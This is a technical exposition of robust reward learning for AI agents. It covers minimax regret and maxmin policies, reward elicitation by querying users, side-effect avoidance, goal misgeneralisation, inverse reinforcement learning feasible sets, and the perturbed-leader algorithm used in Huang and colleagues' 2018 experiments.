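On the largest problems, the random lines got within 1% after 32.5 seconds, with only 842 of the roughly 10,700 policies. Oh and Kim report no 1% result for πWitness on the three larger sizes, where they stopped each run after 20 minutes. Even the largest problems are small, with 64 states and four unknown numbers, yet they produce more than ten thousand candidate policies. McMahan, Gordon and Blum had solved maxmin problems with tens of thousands of states. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011), Regan and Boutilier concede that the whole nondominated set is generally too large to help much. They prune it and add to it while the user answers questions.

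### Which rewards to ask about

Reward elicitation means learning about the reward by asking the user questions. Regan and Boutilier give reasons why the user can't just write down the whole reward function. People struggle to turn preferences into exact numbers, and the function needs a number for every state and action. The user may also confuse a state's immediate reward with the value of the states it leads to, a problem their method doesn't solve.

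Their questions have the form "Is the reward for this action in this state at least b?", with b halfway between the current upper and lower limits. Either answer halves the interval. The user doesn't have to think in numbers, because the question can become a choice between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble.

The harder part is deciding which reward to ask about. The obvious method is to halve the widest interval. Regan and Boutilier's better method, the "current solution" strategy, multiplies each interval's width by how often the agent's policy or the adversary's rival policy visits that state and action, whichever visits more often. It then asks about the reward with the largest product, so it never asks about an uncertain reward that neither policy collects.

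Suppose the neighbour hates having her flowers trampled, with u = −1. The agent first asks whether u is at least 0, and she answers no. The short cut could still be up to 0.252 better than the road, so the agent asks whether u is at least −0.5. She answers no again. The short cut is now worth at most 0.26, so the road is better for every remaining u and taking it has zero regret. The agent doesn't need to find out where u lies between −1 and −0.5.

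A maxmin agent using the same strategy would never ask about the flowers, because its policy takes the road and never visits the bed, and it has no rival policy to prompt questions about the bed. This may be partly why maxmin did badly in the experiments.

Regan and Boutilier first tested the methods on 20 random problems, each with ten states and five actions, and so 50 unknown rewards. A simulated user answered every question correctly. With minimax regret and the current solution strategy, the agent needed fewer than 100 questions on average to find a provably optimal policy, and fewer than 50 to find a nearly optimal one. At the end, the combined width of the intervals was still 67.8% of its starting value. Asking questions that halved the widest interval brought the combined width down to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. Except at the very beginning, the regret method even reached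 higher worst-case values than the maxmin methods, because its questions were much more useful.

They then tried a problem in which a manager divides three units of computing resource between two servers as demand changes. The problem has 90 states, ten actions and 900 state–action pairs. Regret fell to almost zero after about 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the pairs. The questions chosen with maxmin covered just over 68%. Two hundred questions would be a lot for a person, but here the answers would come from simulations run by the servers. Assuming that every answer is correct is a more serious limitation, because one wrong answer can remove the true reward from ℛ, and the bound on regret then no longer applies to the true reward.

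### Asking about side effects

An agent can use regret to choose its questions without using it to choose its actions. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) applies this approach to the side-effect problem that Amodei and colleagues posed in 2016. In its example, a robot has to turn off a switch across a building. The shortest route would dirty a carpet. Other routes avoid the carpet but require opening a door, and the quicker of these also require moving a box that may contain something fragile.

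The robot sorts the building's features into free ones, which it may change, locked ones, which it must not change, and unknown ones. It treats each unknown feature as locked unless it asks the user and gets permission to change it. It finds its policy with a linear program that sets the occupancy measure to zero in every state where a locked or unknown feature has changed. This is in effect maxmin with an unlimited penalty for changing any unknown feature.

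To avoid tedious questions, the robot first works out which features could matter. It plans as if it may change everything, and the best route crosses the carpet. It then plans as if it may not change the carpet, and the best route opens a door and moves a box. By repeating this, it finds every policy that would be best under some set of permissions (the same idea as a nondominated policy). Another box and another door are irrelevant because none of these policies touch them, so the robot never asks about them.

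Zhang and colleagues then let the robot ask the user one question, about at most k features. The regret of a question is how much better the robot's policy could have been if it had asked a different question of the same size, under the combination of true permissions that makes this difference largest. For example, asking only about a box has high regret if every route past the boxes also needs permission to open the door.

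They tested the algorithm on a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets, in 1,500 trials. It found a minimax-regret question every time and scaled much better than checking all possible questions. It also beat a greedy method that adds features to the question a few at a time. The advantage was largest when the robot could ask about four features and ten were relevant. When the robot could ask about nearly all the features, even a random question did well.

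A bad choice of question slows the robot down but never makes it unsafe, because the robot still acts only on explicit permission. As with worst-case weights, the guarantee covers only the features on the list. The 2018 algorithm also aims to improve on a safe policy that the robot already has. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) deals with robots that start without one. It aims to minimize the average number of questions needed to find a safe policy or prove that none exists.

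### When the adversary picks the maze

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) apply minimax regret to a related problem, goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, they trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. The cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training, so a mouse that learns to run to the corner scores almost as well as one that learns to look for cheese. When the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse that learned to run to the corner still does so competently.

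The adversary here chooses the training mazes. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is highest in mazes with the cheese away from the corner, so the adversary supplies more of them. The reward function is fixed, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume it is correct even in the rare mazes where the two goals differ. Their method therefore doesn't address misspecified rewards, which they leave to future work.

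A policy within ε of the smallest possible maximum regret is provably also within ε of the best on any mix of mazes from the same space. Ordinary training on a fixed mix has no such guarantee. In the experiments, ordinary training needed about 10% of mazes to have the cheese elsewhere before the mouse learned the right goal, while 1% was enough for all the regret-based methods. The best of them worked at every positive share tested, down to one maze in 100,000, but it calculated the highest possible score exactly. In a harder game with keys and chests, one regret-based method that had to estimate that score did worse than ordinary training.

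Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a maxmin adversary, which looks for mazes where the mouse scores lowest. Most of the mazes it collected had walls blocking every path to the cheese. No mouse can score in such a maze, so the mouse learned almost nothing from training and performed badly even with the cheese in the usual corner. The same thing can happen with an adversary that picks rewards. If every policy scores zero under one reward function in ℛ, and no policy scores below zero under the others, then all policies tie for maxmin.

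Minimax regret has a milder version of this problem. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that some levels may have regret that no policy can reduce any further. Once the agent's regret is no higher on any other level, the adversary keeps choosing those levels, and learning stops even if the agent could still improve on others. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, kept learning in experiments where ordinary minimax-regret training stalled.

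## 2018: The game over rewards consistent with an expert

An agent can narrow down an unknown reward without asking questions by watching an expert do the task, because a reward function that would make the expert's behaviour a serious mistake is probably not the true one. Huang and colleagues built their maxmin problem on this idea. The reward is linear in known features, as in apprenticeship learning, and the adversary may pick any weights consistent with what the expert did.

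The 2018 game uses the expert's behaviour to limit which rewards the adversary can choose, whereas Syed and Schapire's pure maxmin game doesn't involve the expert at all. Her behaviour constrains the agent only through this limit, since Huang and colleagues use her data to get a guarantee, not to mimic her or infer her reward.

### Policies and rewards as polytopes

Let F be the set of feature expectations μ of all policies. With k features, each μ is a list of k numbers. F is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, like a polygon or a cube. Each corner is the μ of some deterministic policy, and mixing policies at random gives the points in between.

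The adversary picks its weights w from the consistent reward set W, which lies inside the cube [−1, 1]ᵏ, and the agent picks the point in F with the highest worst-case value. The shape of W affects how hard the adversary's task is. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning with uncertain models, mentions flat-sided sets as a case with efficient algorithms. Huang and colleagues describe three ways to obtain such a set.

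The simplest is a list of inequalities of the form c · w ≥ b. For example, "grass is no better than road" becomes w_road − w_grass ≥ 0. Observing that a policy earns more or less than a certain amount also gives an inequality, where c is that policy's feature expectations. With enough recorded runs, this inequality holds with a probability so close to one that Huang and colleagues treat it as certain.

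Such inequalities are often hard to come by, so the set can instead rest on an expert whose policy is at most ε worse than the best possible one under the true reward. With μ_E for her feature expectations, W contains every w in the cube that satisfies

$$w \cdot \mu_E \ \ge\ w \cdot \mu - \varepsilon \qquad \text{for all } \mu \in F$$

The expert has to be compared with infinitely many policies μ, but testing a given w requires solving only one planning problem. The agent finds the best policy for w, and if that policy beats the expert by more than ε, w is not in the set. Huang and colleagues also offer a relative version, in which the expert must achieve at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best possible value, provided this value is positive.

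The third way combines several experts, each in her own environment. Expert i is at most εᵢ short of the best policy in environment i, and W contains the weights that satisfy every expert's inequality.

### Learning in one garden and acting in another

The demonstrations and the final task can take place in different environments because only the weights carry over. Each expert's inequality compares her policy with the others available in her environment, while the agent plays the game with the policies available in its own. Huang and colleagues require the features to be the same in all environments, and they assume the weights are too because everyone is doing the same task.

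In the gardens, for example, suppose the agent knows that the goal is worth 1 and each road square −0.1, but knows only that the weights for grass, gravel and flowers are between −1 and 1. Every expert is at most 0.09 short of optimal.

In the first garden, the expert follows the road around the grass. The road is worth 0.458 and the shortcut is worth 0.71 + 0.9g, where g is the weight for grass. Her inequality is 0.458 ≥ 0.71 + 0.9g − 0.09, so g is at most −0.18.

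A second garden has the same layout with gravel in place of the grass, and another expert walks straight across. This means the short cut is at most 0.09 worse than the road, so the weight for gravel is at least −0.38.

Neither garden has any flowers, so the flower feature's expected total is zero for every policy. The flower weight u is therefore multiplied by zero in any expert's inequality, and no demonstration in these gardens could rule out any value of u.

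| Terrain | What the expert did | Weights still possible | Adversary's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grass | walked round it | −1 to −0.18 | −1 |
| Gravel | walked across it | −0.38 or higher | −0.38 |
| Flowers | never saw any | −1 to 1 | −1 |

The agent now enters a third garden, where the road takes five moves and a two-move short cut crosses one square of either gravel or flowers. The road is worth 0.181. If the square is gravel, the short cut is worth at least 0.368, and the agent takes it. If the square is flowers, the short cut could be worth as little as −0.19, so the agent takes the road. The method prevents side effects only through this worst-case comparison. The agent avoids flowers because nothing it has seen stops the adversary from giving them the lowest weight, not because it knows they are fragile.

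The agent treats grass and flowers the same, even though an expert has shown that she dislikes grass and nobody has shown anything about flowers. When the expert avoids a terrain, that puts an upper limit on its weight, which doesn't constrain the adversary because it picks the lowest weights it can. In these gardens, a demonstration changes the agent's behaviour only if somebody walks on the unfamiliar terrain.

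The weight of a new feature can go no lower than −1, although one reviewer of Huang and colleagues' paper explained the agent's avoidance of new features by saying that they "could be arbitrarily bad". A road detour of n moves is worth 2 × 0.9ⁿ − 1, while crossing the flowers is worth −0.19 at worst. The maxmin agent therefore takes a detour of eight moves, worth −0.139, but walks through the flowers if the detour takes nine, worth −0.225. If the designer had let the weights go down to −10, the crossing could have been worth −8.29, and the agent would never have crossed, since no detour is worth less than −1. Huang and colleagues introduce the limits on the weights "WLOG" (without loss of generality), presumably because shrinking all the weights together does not change which policy is best. But once the goal is fixed at 1, the lower limit determines how far the agent will walk to avoid the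 flowers.

### The price of avoiding novelty

The mechanism cannot distinguish a flower bed from a new stretch of paving. If the third garden's short cut crosses paving whose true reward is 0, the agent still avoids it and gets 0.181 instead of 0.71. Adding an inequality such as "paving is no worse than −0.5" would make the agent take the short cut, but someone has to think of adding it, and the method was meant for designers who can't think of everything.

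The adversary gives every unfamiliar terrain the weight −1, so when every route crosses something new, the agent has no reason to prefer one unfamiliar terrain to another. If the routes are otherwise equal, it will take ten steps through a flower bed rather than eleven over paving.

As in Syed and Schapire's game, the agent is not protected from harm that the features don't represent. If φ has no entry for flowers, the agent walks through the flower bed for a "guaranteed" 0.71. If its sensors classify the bed as gravel, the guarantee is 0.368, and it still crosses. The designer therefore needs software that registers a flower bed as something other than road, grass or gravel. Another reviewer called the paper's assumptions very restrictive and pointed out that the algorithms, not just the proofs, depend on them.

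### Two routes and three criteria

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference from apprenticeship learning using an example with two routes to choose from and two candidate rewards. The expert takes the top route.

| Route | First reward | Second reward | Lowest value | Smallest lead over the expert | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 100 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 20 |
| Bottom | 90 | 90 | 90 | −10 | 10 |

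Under the second reward, the expert gives up 20 by taking the top route. This loss is within the tolerance ε = 25, so both rewards are consistent with her behaviour, as is any weighted average of the two.

The maxmin policy takes the bottom route, which guarantees 90. Choosing a route at random doesn't help, because any chance of taking the top route lowers the agent's average under the second reward.

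Syed and Schapire's criterion is how much more reward the agent gets than the expert in the worst case. The expert took the top route, and the agent does the same, because copying her can never do worse than she did, while the bottom route could get 10 less. Choosing randomly between the routes does no better by this criterion.

An agent that minimises its maximum regret takes the bottom route if it must choose one. If it can randomise, and takes the top route with probability p, its expected regret is 10(1 − p) under the first reward and 20p under the second. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at p = 1/3. The agent therefore takes the bottom route two times in three, and its expected regret is at most about 6.7 under either reward.

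A reviewer who had read this example still asked why apprenticeship learning would not return the same policy as the maxmin method. Both methods use the same payoffs, but apprenticeship learning subtracts the expert's value from each one before looking for the worst case, so the top route is guaranteed to score zero.

Huang and colleagues call the bottom route more robust, and giving up 10 to insure against losing 20 looks sensible. But the expert's choice matters surprisingly little here. If she is nearly perfect, with ε = 5, the second reward is no longer consistent, but an equal blend of the two still is. Under that blend the top route is worth 85 and the bottom route 90, so the agent still overrules her. The two routes tie at 90 only when ε = 0, because the bottom route is worth 90 under every candidate, while her inequality guarantees only that the top is worth at least 90 − ε. Similarly,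 if the agent went back to the second garden, where it watched an expert cross the gravel, it would take the road that she rejected, because the road is worth 0.458 for certain and the gravel is guaranteed to be worth only at least 0.368.

### Zero weights, small weights and shifted weights

The definition of W has some awkward consequences that Huang and colleagues do not discuss. They follow from the inequalities alone.

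Setting all the weights to zero makes every policy worth 0, so the expert's inequality becomes 0 ≥ −ε, which always holds. If that inequality is the only thing that defines W, W always contains the zero reward. The value of the game then can't be more than 0, and all policies whose value is never negative under any reward in W tie. In the two-route example, adding the zero reward to the candidates lowers the minimum value of both routes to 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. The example gives a clear answer only because Huang and colleagues consider just the two rewards and their blends.

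Zero weights also satisfy every other expert's inequality, so W is never empty, even when the experts contradict each other. Huang and colleagues consider the ability to combine experts who disagree an advantage of their method. But if two perfect experts take different routes in the same environment, only the rewards that make both routes equally good remain, and the designer gets no warning that one of the experts may be wrong.

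Small weights are nearly as bad. Under a third reward, the top route is worth 0 and the bottom 100, so the expert's choice falls short by 100, four times what ε = 25 allows. Dividing all the weights by four reduces the shortfall to exactly 25, which makes the reward consistent. Huang and colleagues use this kind of shrinking in a proof about planners that make small errors. If an expert falls short by ε + η under some weights, multiplying the weights by ε/(ε + η) makes them consistent.

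Scaling a reward down does not change how it ranks the policies. So whenever ε is above zero, the expert's behaviour can't rule out any ranking of policies, including the exact opposite of her own. It can only limit the size of the rewards that produce that ranking. The relative version of the inequality doesn't have this problem, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies both sides by that number.

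Shifting a reward does more damage, since it can reverse the maxmin choice, as with the constant of 100 that moved the agent from policy A to policy B. Here 30 is enough, added to both routes under the second reward:

| Route | First reward | Second reward, plus 30 | Lowest value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bottom | 90 | 120 | 90 |

The best route under each reward is the same as before, and the expert's return under the second is still 20 below the best possible, so her behaviour fits the new numbers exactly as well as the old ones. But the maxmin policy is now the top route.

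In some tasks, the maxmin rule permits every policy. Consider a task that never ends, on a map where each square has exactly one type of terrain, and let every terrain have the weight −1. Every policy then has the value −1/(1 − γ), so this reward is consistent with any expert. No weights in the cube can give a lower value, so all policies have the same worst case.

The designer can easily fix the scale by holding one weight at a known value, as in the gardens, where the goal has a weight of 1. This removes the zero reward from W, and the adversary can no longer shrink all the weights together. Huang and colleagues seem to have fixed the scale in a similar way in their 2018 gridworld experiment, since the target square had a reward of 10 and they kept only maps where the agent could reach the target under every consistent reward.

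To fix the offset, the designer has to identify something that is worth the same under every candidate reward and measure everything else relative to it. In the gardens example, this is the road, whose weight is known. The three criteria for the two routes are one rule with different zero points. Plain maxmin uses the values unchanged, the lead over the expert sets the expert's value to zero under each reward, and regret sets the best policy's value to zero under each reward.

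The choice of reference policy, whose value is set to zero under every candidate reward, can change which route the agent takes. The agent takes the top route when values are measured against the expert's route. If the bottom route is the reference instead, the top is worth +10 or −20 depending on the reward, so the agent takes the bottom, which is always worth 0. A designer who subtracts a reference policy's value therefore needs a reason for choosing that policy, such as that people already trust it. Raw values are fine when every candidate reward counts something with a natural zero, like money or injuries.

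### Estimating the set from data

Later research calls the consistent reward set the "feasible reward set", and much of it is about how well an agent can estimate the set from limited data. Ng and Russell introduced the idea implicitly in 2000, and an explicit definition followed in 2021, according to *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024). *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) defines a reward as feasible if no action in any state has a positive advantage. An action's advantage is what the agent would gain by taking it once and then returning to the expert's policy. That definition of feasibility is stricter than the 2018 inequality, which applies only to the expert's total value from the start and lets her fall short by ε.

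Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much data the estimate requires. They proved that on the hardest problems, any algorithm needs a number of samples of the order of

$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\epsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\right)$$

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the length of an episode, ϵ is the permitted error in the estimated set (not the expert's shortfall) and δ is the permitted probability of failure. Sampling every state and action equally often comes within logarithmic factors of this bound. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and doubling the length of the episodes takes eight times as many. When there are many states, doubling their number takes roughly four times as many. These are reward functions with a separate number for every state and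 action, however. Huang and colleagues have only k unknown weights, which ought to make their problem a good deal easier. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) takes the theory some way in this direction, to environments that are linear in known features.

The bound also assumes that the algorithm can try any action in any state. Recordings of an expert don't show where the actions she never took would have led. For learning from recordings alone, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli study two substitutes for the feasible set, a subset and a superset of it. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes these as the tightest such sets that an algorithm can learn. A maxmin agent should use the superset, because the subset could leave out the true reward. The superset contains the true reward whenever the feasible set does, so a guarantee over all of it is valid, though more cautious than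 necessary.

Adding imperfect experts makes the set of consistent rewards smaller but harder to estimate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) shows that estimating it takes more data than with a single optimal expert. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the optimal expert. Like Huang and colleagues, they give each demonstrator a permitted shortfall and keep the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its limit. All their demonstrators work in the same environment.

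Kim and colleagues also give a condition under which a new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set of feasible rewards. Suppose the earlier demonstrators visited Z different state-action pairs between them, and the new one spends a share α of her time on other pairs. The set shrinks if her permitted shortfall is below α/Z. A reward of 1/Z for each familiar pair and zero for any other is feasible before she is added, because the earlier demonstrators are optimal under it. She falls short by α/Z under this reward, which is more than she is allowed, so it is no longer feasible. An adversary would use this sort of reward to penalize visits to unfamiliar pairs.

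The condition is demanding. With 100 familiar pairs and a newcomer who spends a fifth of her time elsewhere, the permitted shortfall must be under 0.002, partly because Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one over all pairs, which makes each reward tiny. This fixes the scale and excludes the zero reward, but it still allows the constant reward, under which all policies are equally good. To avoid such useless answers, they choose a reward that puts the demonstrators as far ahead as possible of a policy known to be bad. They can also penalize rewards that make unobserved actions look optimal. This again builds in caution about novelty, but through the choice of a single reward rather than through an adversary.

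In their experiment, each demonstrator knew about one of 20 shortcuts on a 20-by-20 grid. With one demonstrator, the truly optimal policy fell 0.389 short of the best policy under the reward the method chose. With all 20, the gap was 0.043. A standard method that fits one reward to the pooled data barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. However, the method must be given the demonstrators' shortfalls as inputs. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them when they are unknown, but too small a value can exclude the true reward, and then the guarantee no longer covers it.

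Demonstrations also don't determine the limits on the size of the rewards, so these have to be chosen. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), Lazzati and Metelli point out that the feasible set is unbounded, so the worst-case regret of every policy is infinite unless the set is restricted. The usual restriction, as in 2018, is to keep each reward between −1 and 1, but they object that nobody knows what bias this introduces. They prefer to plan for the average of the rewards in a bounded part of the set, which is less cautious than planning for the worst one.

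In another paper, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) defend using the worst case. Their feasible set can draw on both demonstrations and stated preferences, and they choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss over that set. In planning, that loss is regret. They use the remaining loss to measure how uninformative the feedback was. Their algorithm estimates how much better one given policy is than another, but doesn't produce a policy.

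Lazzati and Metelli tried the algorithm on a simulated person, Alice, who assigns values to three kinds of object on a road. By her true reward, one policy was better than another by 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, including demonstrations and comparisons, the feasible set still allowed any difference from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm estimated the difference as 0.2, with a possible error of 0.82. Even with error-free feedback and only three unknown values, there was not enough information to determine which policy Alice preferred. When the possible error is this large, they say, the only options are to collect more feedback or to accept something weaker than a worst-case guarantee.

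## Computing the maxmin policy, and the 2018 experiments

In the 2003 sensor game, the opponent chose from a list of at most 328 cost vectors, but the consistent reward set W is not given as a list. The adversary's pure strategies are the corners of W, and with 25 features the cube [−1, 1]²⁵ alone has about 34 million corners, before an expert's inequality creates any new ones. The agent's pure strategies are the deterministic policies, and a 50-by-50 map with four moves per square has more than 10¹⁵⁰⁰ of them.

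Huang and colleagues give two algorithms that work without listing either side's strategies. Both use an ordinary planner, which takes one reward function and returns the best policy for it and that policy's feature expectations μ. The exact algorithm is slow in practice, so they ran their experiments with an approximate one.

### Separation oracles

A separation oracle is an algorithm that tests whether a point x lies in a convex set P. (A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.) If x is in P, the oracle returns "yes". Otherwise it returns a vector h and a number c such that

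$$h \cdot y \le c \ \text{ for all } y \in P, \qquad \text{but} \qquad h \cdot x > c$$

This inequality describes a flat wall with x on one side and all of P on the other.

The oracle for W compares the expert's value under w with that of the planner's best policy for w, and rejects w if the expert's value is more than ε lower. The wall is the inequality that w violates. In the first garden, for example, a grass weight of 0 gives the short cut a value of 0.71 and the expert 0.458. The gap of 0.252 exceeds the permitted 0.09, so the oracle rejects 0, and the wall rules out every grass weight above −0.18.

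The agent also needs an oracle that decides whether a given point is in F, the set of all achievable feature expectations. The planner instead finds the best point of F for any given weights. An algorithm for either problem can be turned into an algorithm for the other with only a polynomial increase in running time, which is a classic result in combinatorial optimisation.

The conversion searches for weights under which the proposed point would be worth more than any policy can achieve. Suppose the proposed point is a route in the first garden with 1 unit of road, no grass and 0.81 units of goal. With weights of −0.1 for road, −0.5 for grass and 1 for the goal, it would be worth 0.71, but the planner's best policy is worth 0.458. No policy can therefore have those feature expectations, and the wall is the statement that no policy's value under these weights exceeds 0.458. If the search finds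 no such weights, the point is in F.

### The exact method

The ellipsoid method uses a separation oracle to search for a point in a convex set. It starts with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, large enough to contain the whole set, and tests whether the centre is in the set. If it isn't, the oracle gives a hyperplane that separates the centre from the set. The method then draws a smaller ellipsoid around the part on the set's side and tests the new centre. The volume shrinks at every step, so after a polynomial number of steps the method has either found a point in the set or shown that the set is empty. To find the best point, it adds a requirement such as "value at least 0.4" and adjusts the number to find the highest value that a point in the set can achieve.

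Huang and colleagues write the maxmin problem as a linear program over the k feature expectations and a guaranteed value z:

$$\max_{\mu,\,z}\ z \quad \text{subject to}\quad z \le w \cdot \mu \ \text{ for all } w \in W, \qquad \mu \in F$$

The program has only k + 1 unknowns but infinitely many constraints, one for each w in W. The ellipsoid method copes with this because it needs only a separation oracle for the pairs (μ, z):

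1. Test whether μ is in F. If it isn't, return the wall from the oracle for F.
2. If it is, find the weights w* in W that give μ its lowest value. This takes another run of the ellipsoid method, with the oracle for W.
3. If z is no higher than w* · μ, return "yes". Otherwise, return the constraint z ≤ w* · μ as the wall.

The answer is a vector μ* of feature expectations, but the agent needs a policy. To get one, the method tests μ* with the oracle for F once more and records every policy the planner returns. Any point the oracle accepts is a weighted average of the recorded policies' feature expectations. A small linear program finds the weights, so the exact solution is again a lottery, in which the agent picks each policy with probability equal to its weight.

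The theorem shows that the whole method runs in polynomial time if the planner is exact and also runs in polynomial time. Here, polynomial means polynomial in the number of bits needed to write down the environment and its features. This is fine for a map, where the states are squares. But a room with 30 objects, each of which can be in or out of its place, has about a billion states, and writing them all down is already a problem.

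Even on a map the method is slow, because it runs the ellipsoid method inside the ellipsoid method. If every run took 1,000 steps, the agent might have to solve two million planning problems. Another reviewer asked how many planner calls each algorithm makes, so that readers could compare them. The published paper gives a count for the approximate algorithm but describes the exact one only as polynomial.

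### Following a perturbed leader

The approximate algorithm comes from research on repeated decisions. *Efficient algorithms for online decision problems* (Kalai and Vempala, 2005) considers a player who chooses an option in every round and only afterwards sees the loss each option would have given. An obvious strategy, called follow the leader, is to choose the option with the lowest total loss so far.

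Choosing the leader every round can work badly. Suppose two options have losses of 0 and ½ in the first round, 1 and 0 in the second, 0 and 1 in the third, and continue alternating this way. From the second round on, the leader is always the option about to have a loss of 1, so the player loses 1 every round, while sticking with either option would have lost about ½ per round on average. Any deterministic rule has this weakness, because an opponent who can predict the player's choice can assign a loss to only that option.

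Kalai and Vempala add random numbers to the totals before picking the leader, an idea close to one that James Hannan had in the 1950s. Larger random numbers make the player harder to predict but slower to notice that one option really is better. If the numbers are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1/δ, the player's expected total cost over T rounds exceeds that of the best fixed option by at most

$$\delta R A T + \frac{D}{\delta}$$

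where R is the highest possible cost in a round, A is the largest size of a cost vector and D is the largest distance between two options, with sizes and distances both measured by adding up absolute values. The best choice of δ gives 2√(DRAT). The total excess grows only as the square root of T, so the average excess per round shrinks towards zero.

The method also works when there are too many options to list. To choose a route through a road network, the player adds noise to each road's total travel time, rather than each route's, and runs a shortest-path algorithm. Huang and colleagues do the same with policies, adding noise to the k features and running the planner. They rejected multiplicative weights because that method stores a weight for every pure strategy. Syed and Schapire could use multiplicative weights because their adversary's set has only k corners.

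In the maxmin game, both players follow a perturbed leader:

1. Choose the number of rounds T and set δ = 1/(k√T). Start with any policy and any weights in W.
2. Add up all the weights that the adversary has played so far, and add a random number between 0 and 1/δ to each feature's total. Have the planner find the best policy for this combined reward, and record its feature expectations.
3. Add up the feature expectations of the agent's earlier policies, and add new random numbers from the same range. Find the weights in W that give this total the lowest value, and record them as the adversary's move.
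4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are T policies.
5. Return the mixed policy that picks each of the T policies with probability 1/T.

Step 2 solves one planning problem. Step 3 is a linear optimisation over W, so it calls the oracle for W many times. If an expert defines W, each call solves another planning problem.

For five features and 5,000 rounds, the random numbers go up to about 354. A feature's total can change by at most 1 per round, so for the first few hundred rounds the noise can easily outweigh everything the adversary has played. The noise is also never negative, so the agent starts out planning as if walking on most terrains earned a reward.

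### How loose the guarantee is

With probability at least 1 − 2ξ, the worst-case value of the resulting policy falls short of the true maxmin value by at most

$$\frac{k^2\left(6 + 4\sqrt{\ln(1/\xi)}\right)}{\sqrt{T}}$$

The proof applies the perturbed-leader bound once to each player. Because the adversary has low regret, the agent's average value is not much higher than it would have been under the worst fixed weights in W. The agent also has low regret, so its average value is not much below what the best fixed policy would have got against the same sequence of weights. That best policy's value is at least the maxmin value, because the average of the adversary's weights is a point in W. Each player's regret contributes half of the error. The players react to each other's earlier moves, so Huang and colleagues use Hutter and Poland's later extension of the perturbed-leader bound, which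 covers opponents that react in this way.

With ξ = 0.05, which makes the guarantee hold with probability at least 90%, the formula gives:

| Features | Rounds | Largest shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5,000 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 500,000 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 10.4 million | 0.1 |
| 25 | 325 | 448 |

Whether 4.6 is large depends on the scale, which is handled carelessly in the proof. The proof assumes that the entries of μ add up to at most k, which is 5 here. But Huang and colleagues define μ as a discounted total, so at γ = 0.95 an agent that stays on one terrain forever collects 20 units of that terrain's feature. If all five features can be present at once, the entries can add up to 100.

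The easiest repair is to multiply every feature by 1 − γ, which turns the discounted totals into averages. The theorem then holds as stated. But on a map with one terrain per square and weights between −1 and 1, every policy has a value between −1 and 1. The values of any two policies therefore differ by at most 2, so an error of 4.6 excludes no policy.

The alternative is to keep the discounted totals and put the correct constants for such a map into the proof. The bound on the shortfall is then about 6.9, on a scale from −20 to 20, which is valid but loose. Much of the looseness seems to come from constants that have to cover every possible set of features, and the algorithm may well do much better than its bound. Because the bound can't show that 5,000 rounds are enough, the evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

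### When the planner makes mistakes

Exact planners exist for small maps but not for most other tasks. Huang and colleagues therefore extend the approximate algorithm to work with planners that can get within any chosen error η of the best policy in time polynomial in the problem size and 1/η.

An error in step 2 does little harm, since following an approximate leader works nearly as well as following the exact one. An error in the oracle for W causes more trouble. An approximate planner may miss the policy that shows the expert's choice is bad, so the oracle may accept weights it should reject. It can even accept two nearby weight vectors and reject their midpoint. The accepted points therefore need not form a convex set, but the ellipsoid method was designed for convex sets.

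Huang and colleagues call this a "weird separation oracle", a term from earlier work on combinatorial optimisation, and prove that the method still works with it. When the oracle rejects a point, the hyperplane it returns is still valid for every reward in W. If it wrongly accepts some weights, shrinking them slightly puts them back in W. The final guarantee gets worse by 4c, where c is chosen by the designer.

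A small c requires an extremely accurate planner. For k = 5, T = 5,000, ε = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the paper's formula allows the oracle's planner an error of only 0.0000002. The permitted error is also proportional to ε, so if the designer assumes a perfect expert, the planner must be perfect too. Reinforcement learning from sampled experience doesn't guarantee this accuracy, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

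### A terrain the expert never saw

The first experiment resembles the gardens on a larger scale. The expert's map has 10 by 10 squares with equal shares of four terrains, and the agent's map has 50 by 50 squares with equal shares of five. The target gives a reward of 10. In the reported results, a step on the four familiar terrains gives a reward of −0.5, −0.2, −0.4 or −0.1. The discount factor is 0.95, and W contains the rewards under which the expert is within ε = 0.5 of optimal.

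Huang and colleagues ran the perturbed-leader algorithm for 5,000 rounds and compared the maxmin agent with a baseline over 100 runs with the same expert. The baseline agent knew the correct rewards for the four familiar terrains and drew a random reward between −1 and 0 for the fifth. It sometimes walked across the fifth terrain, while the maxmin agent never did. On the other four terrains, the maxmin agent divided its steps in roughly the same way as the expert. This matches the theory, because the adversary can't greatly lower the weights of the terrains that the expert walks on.

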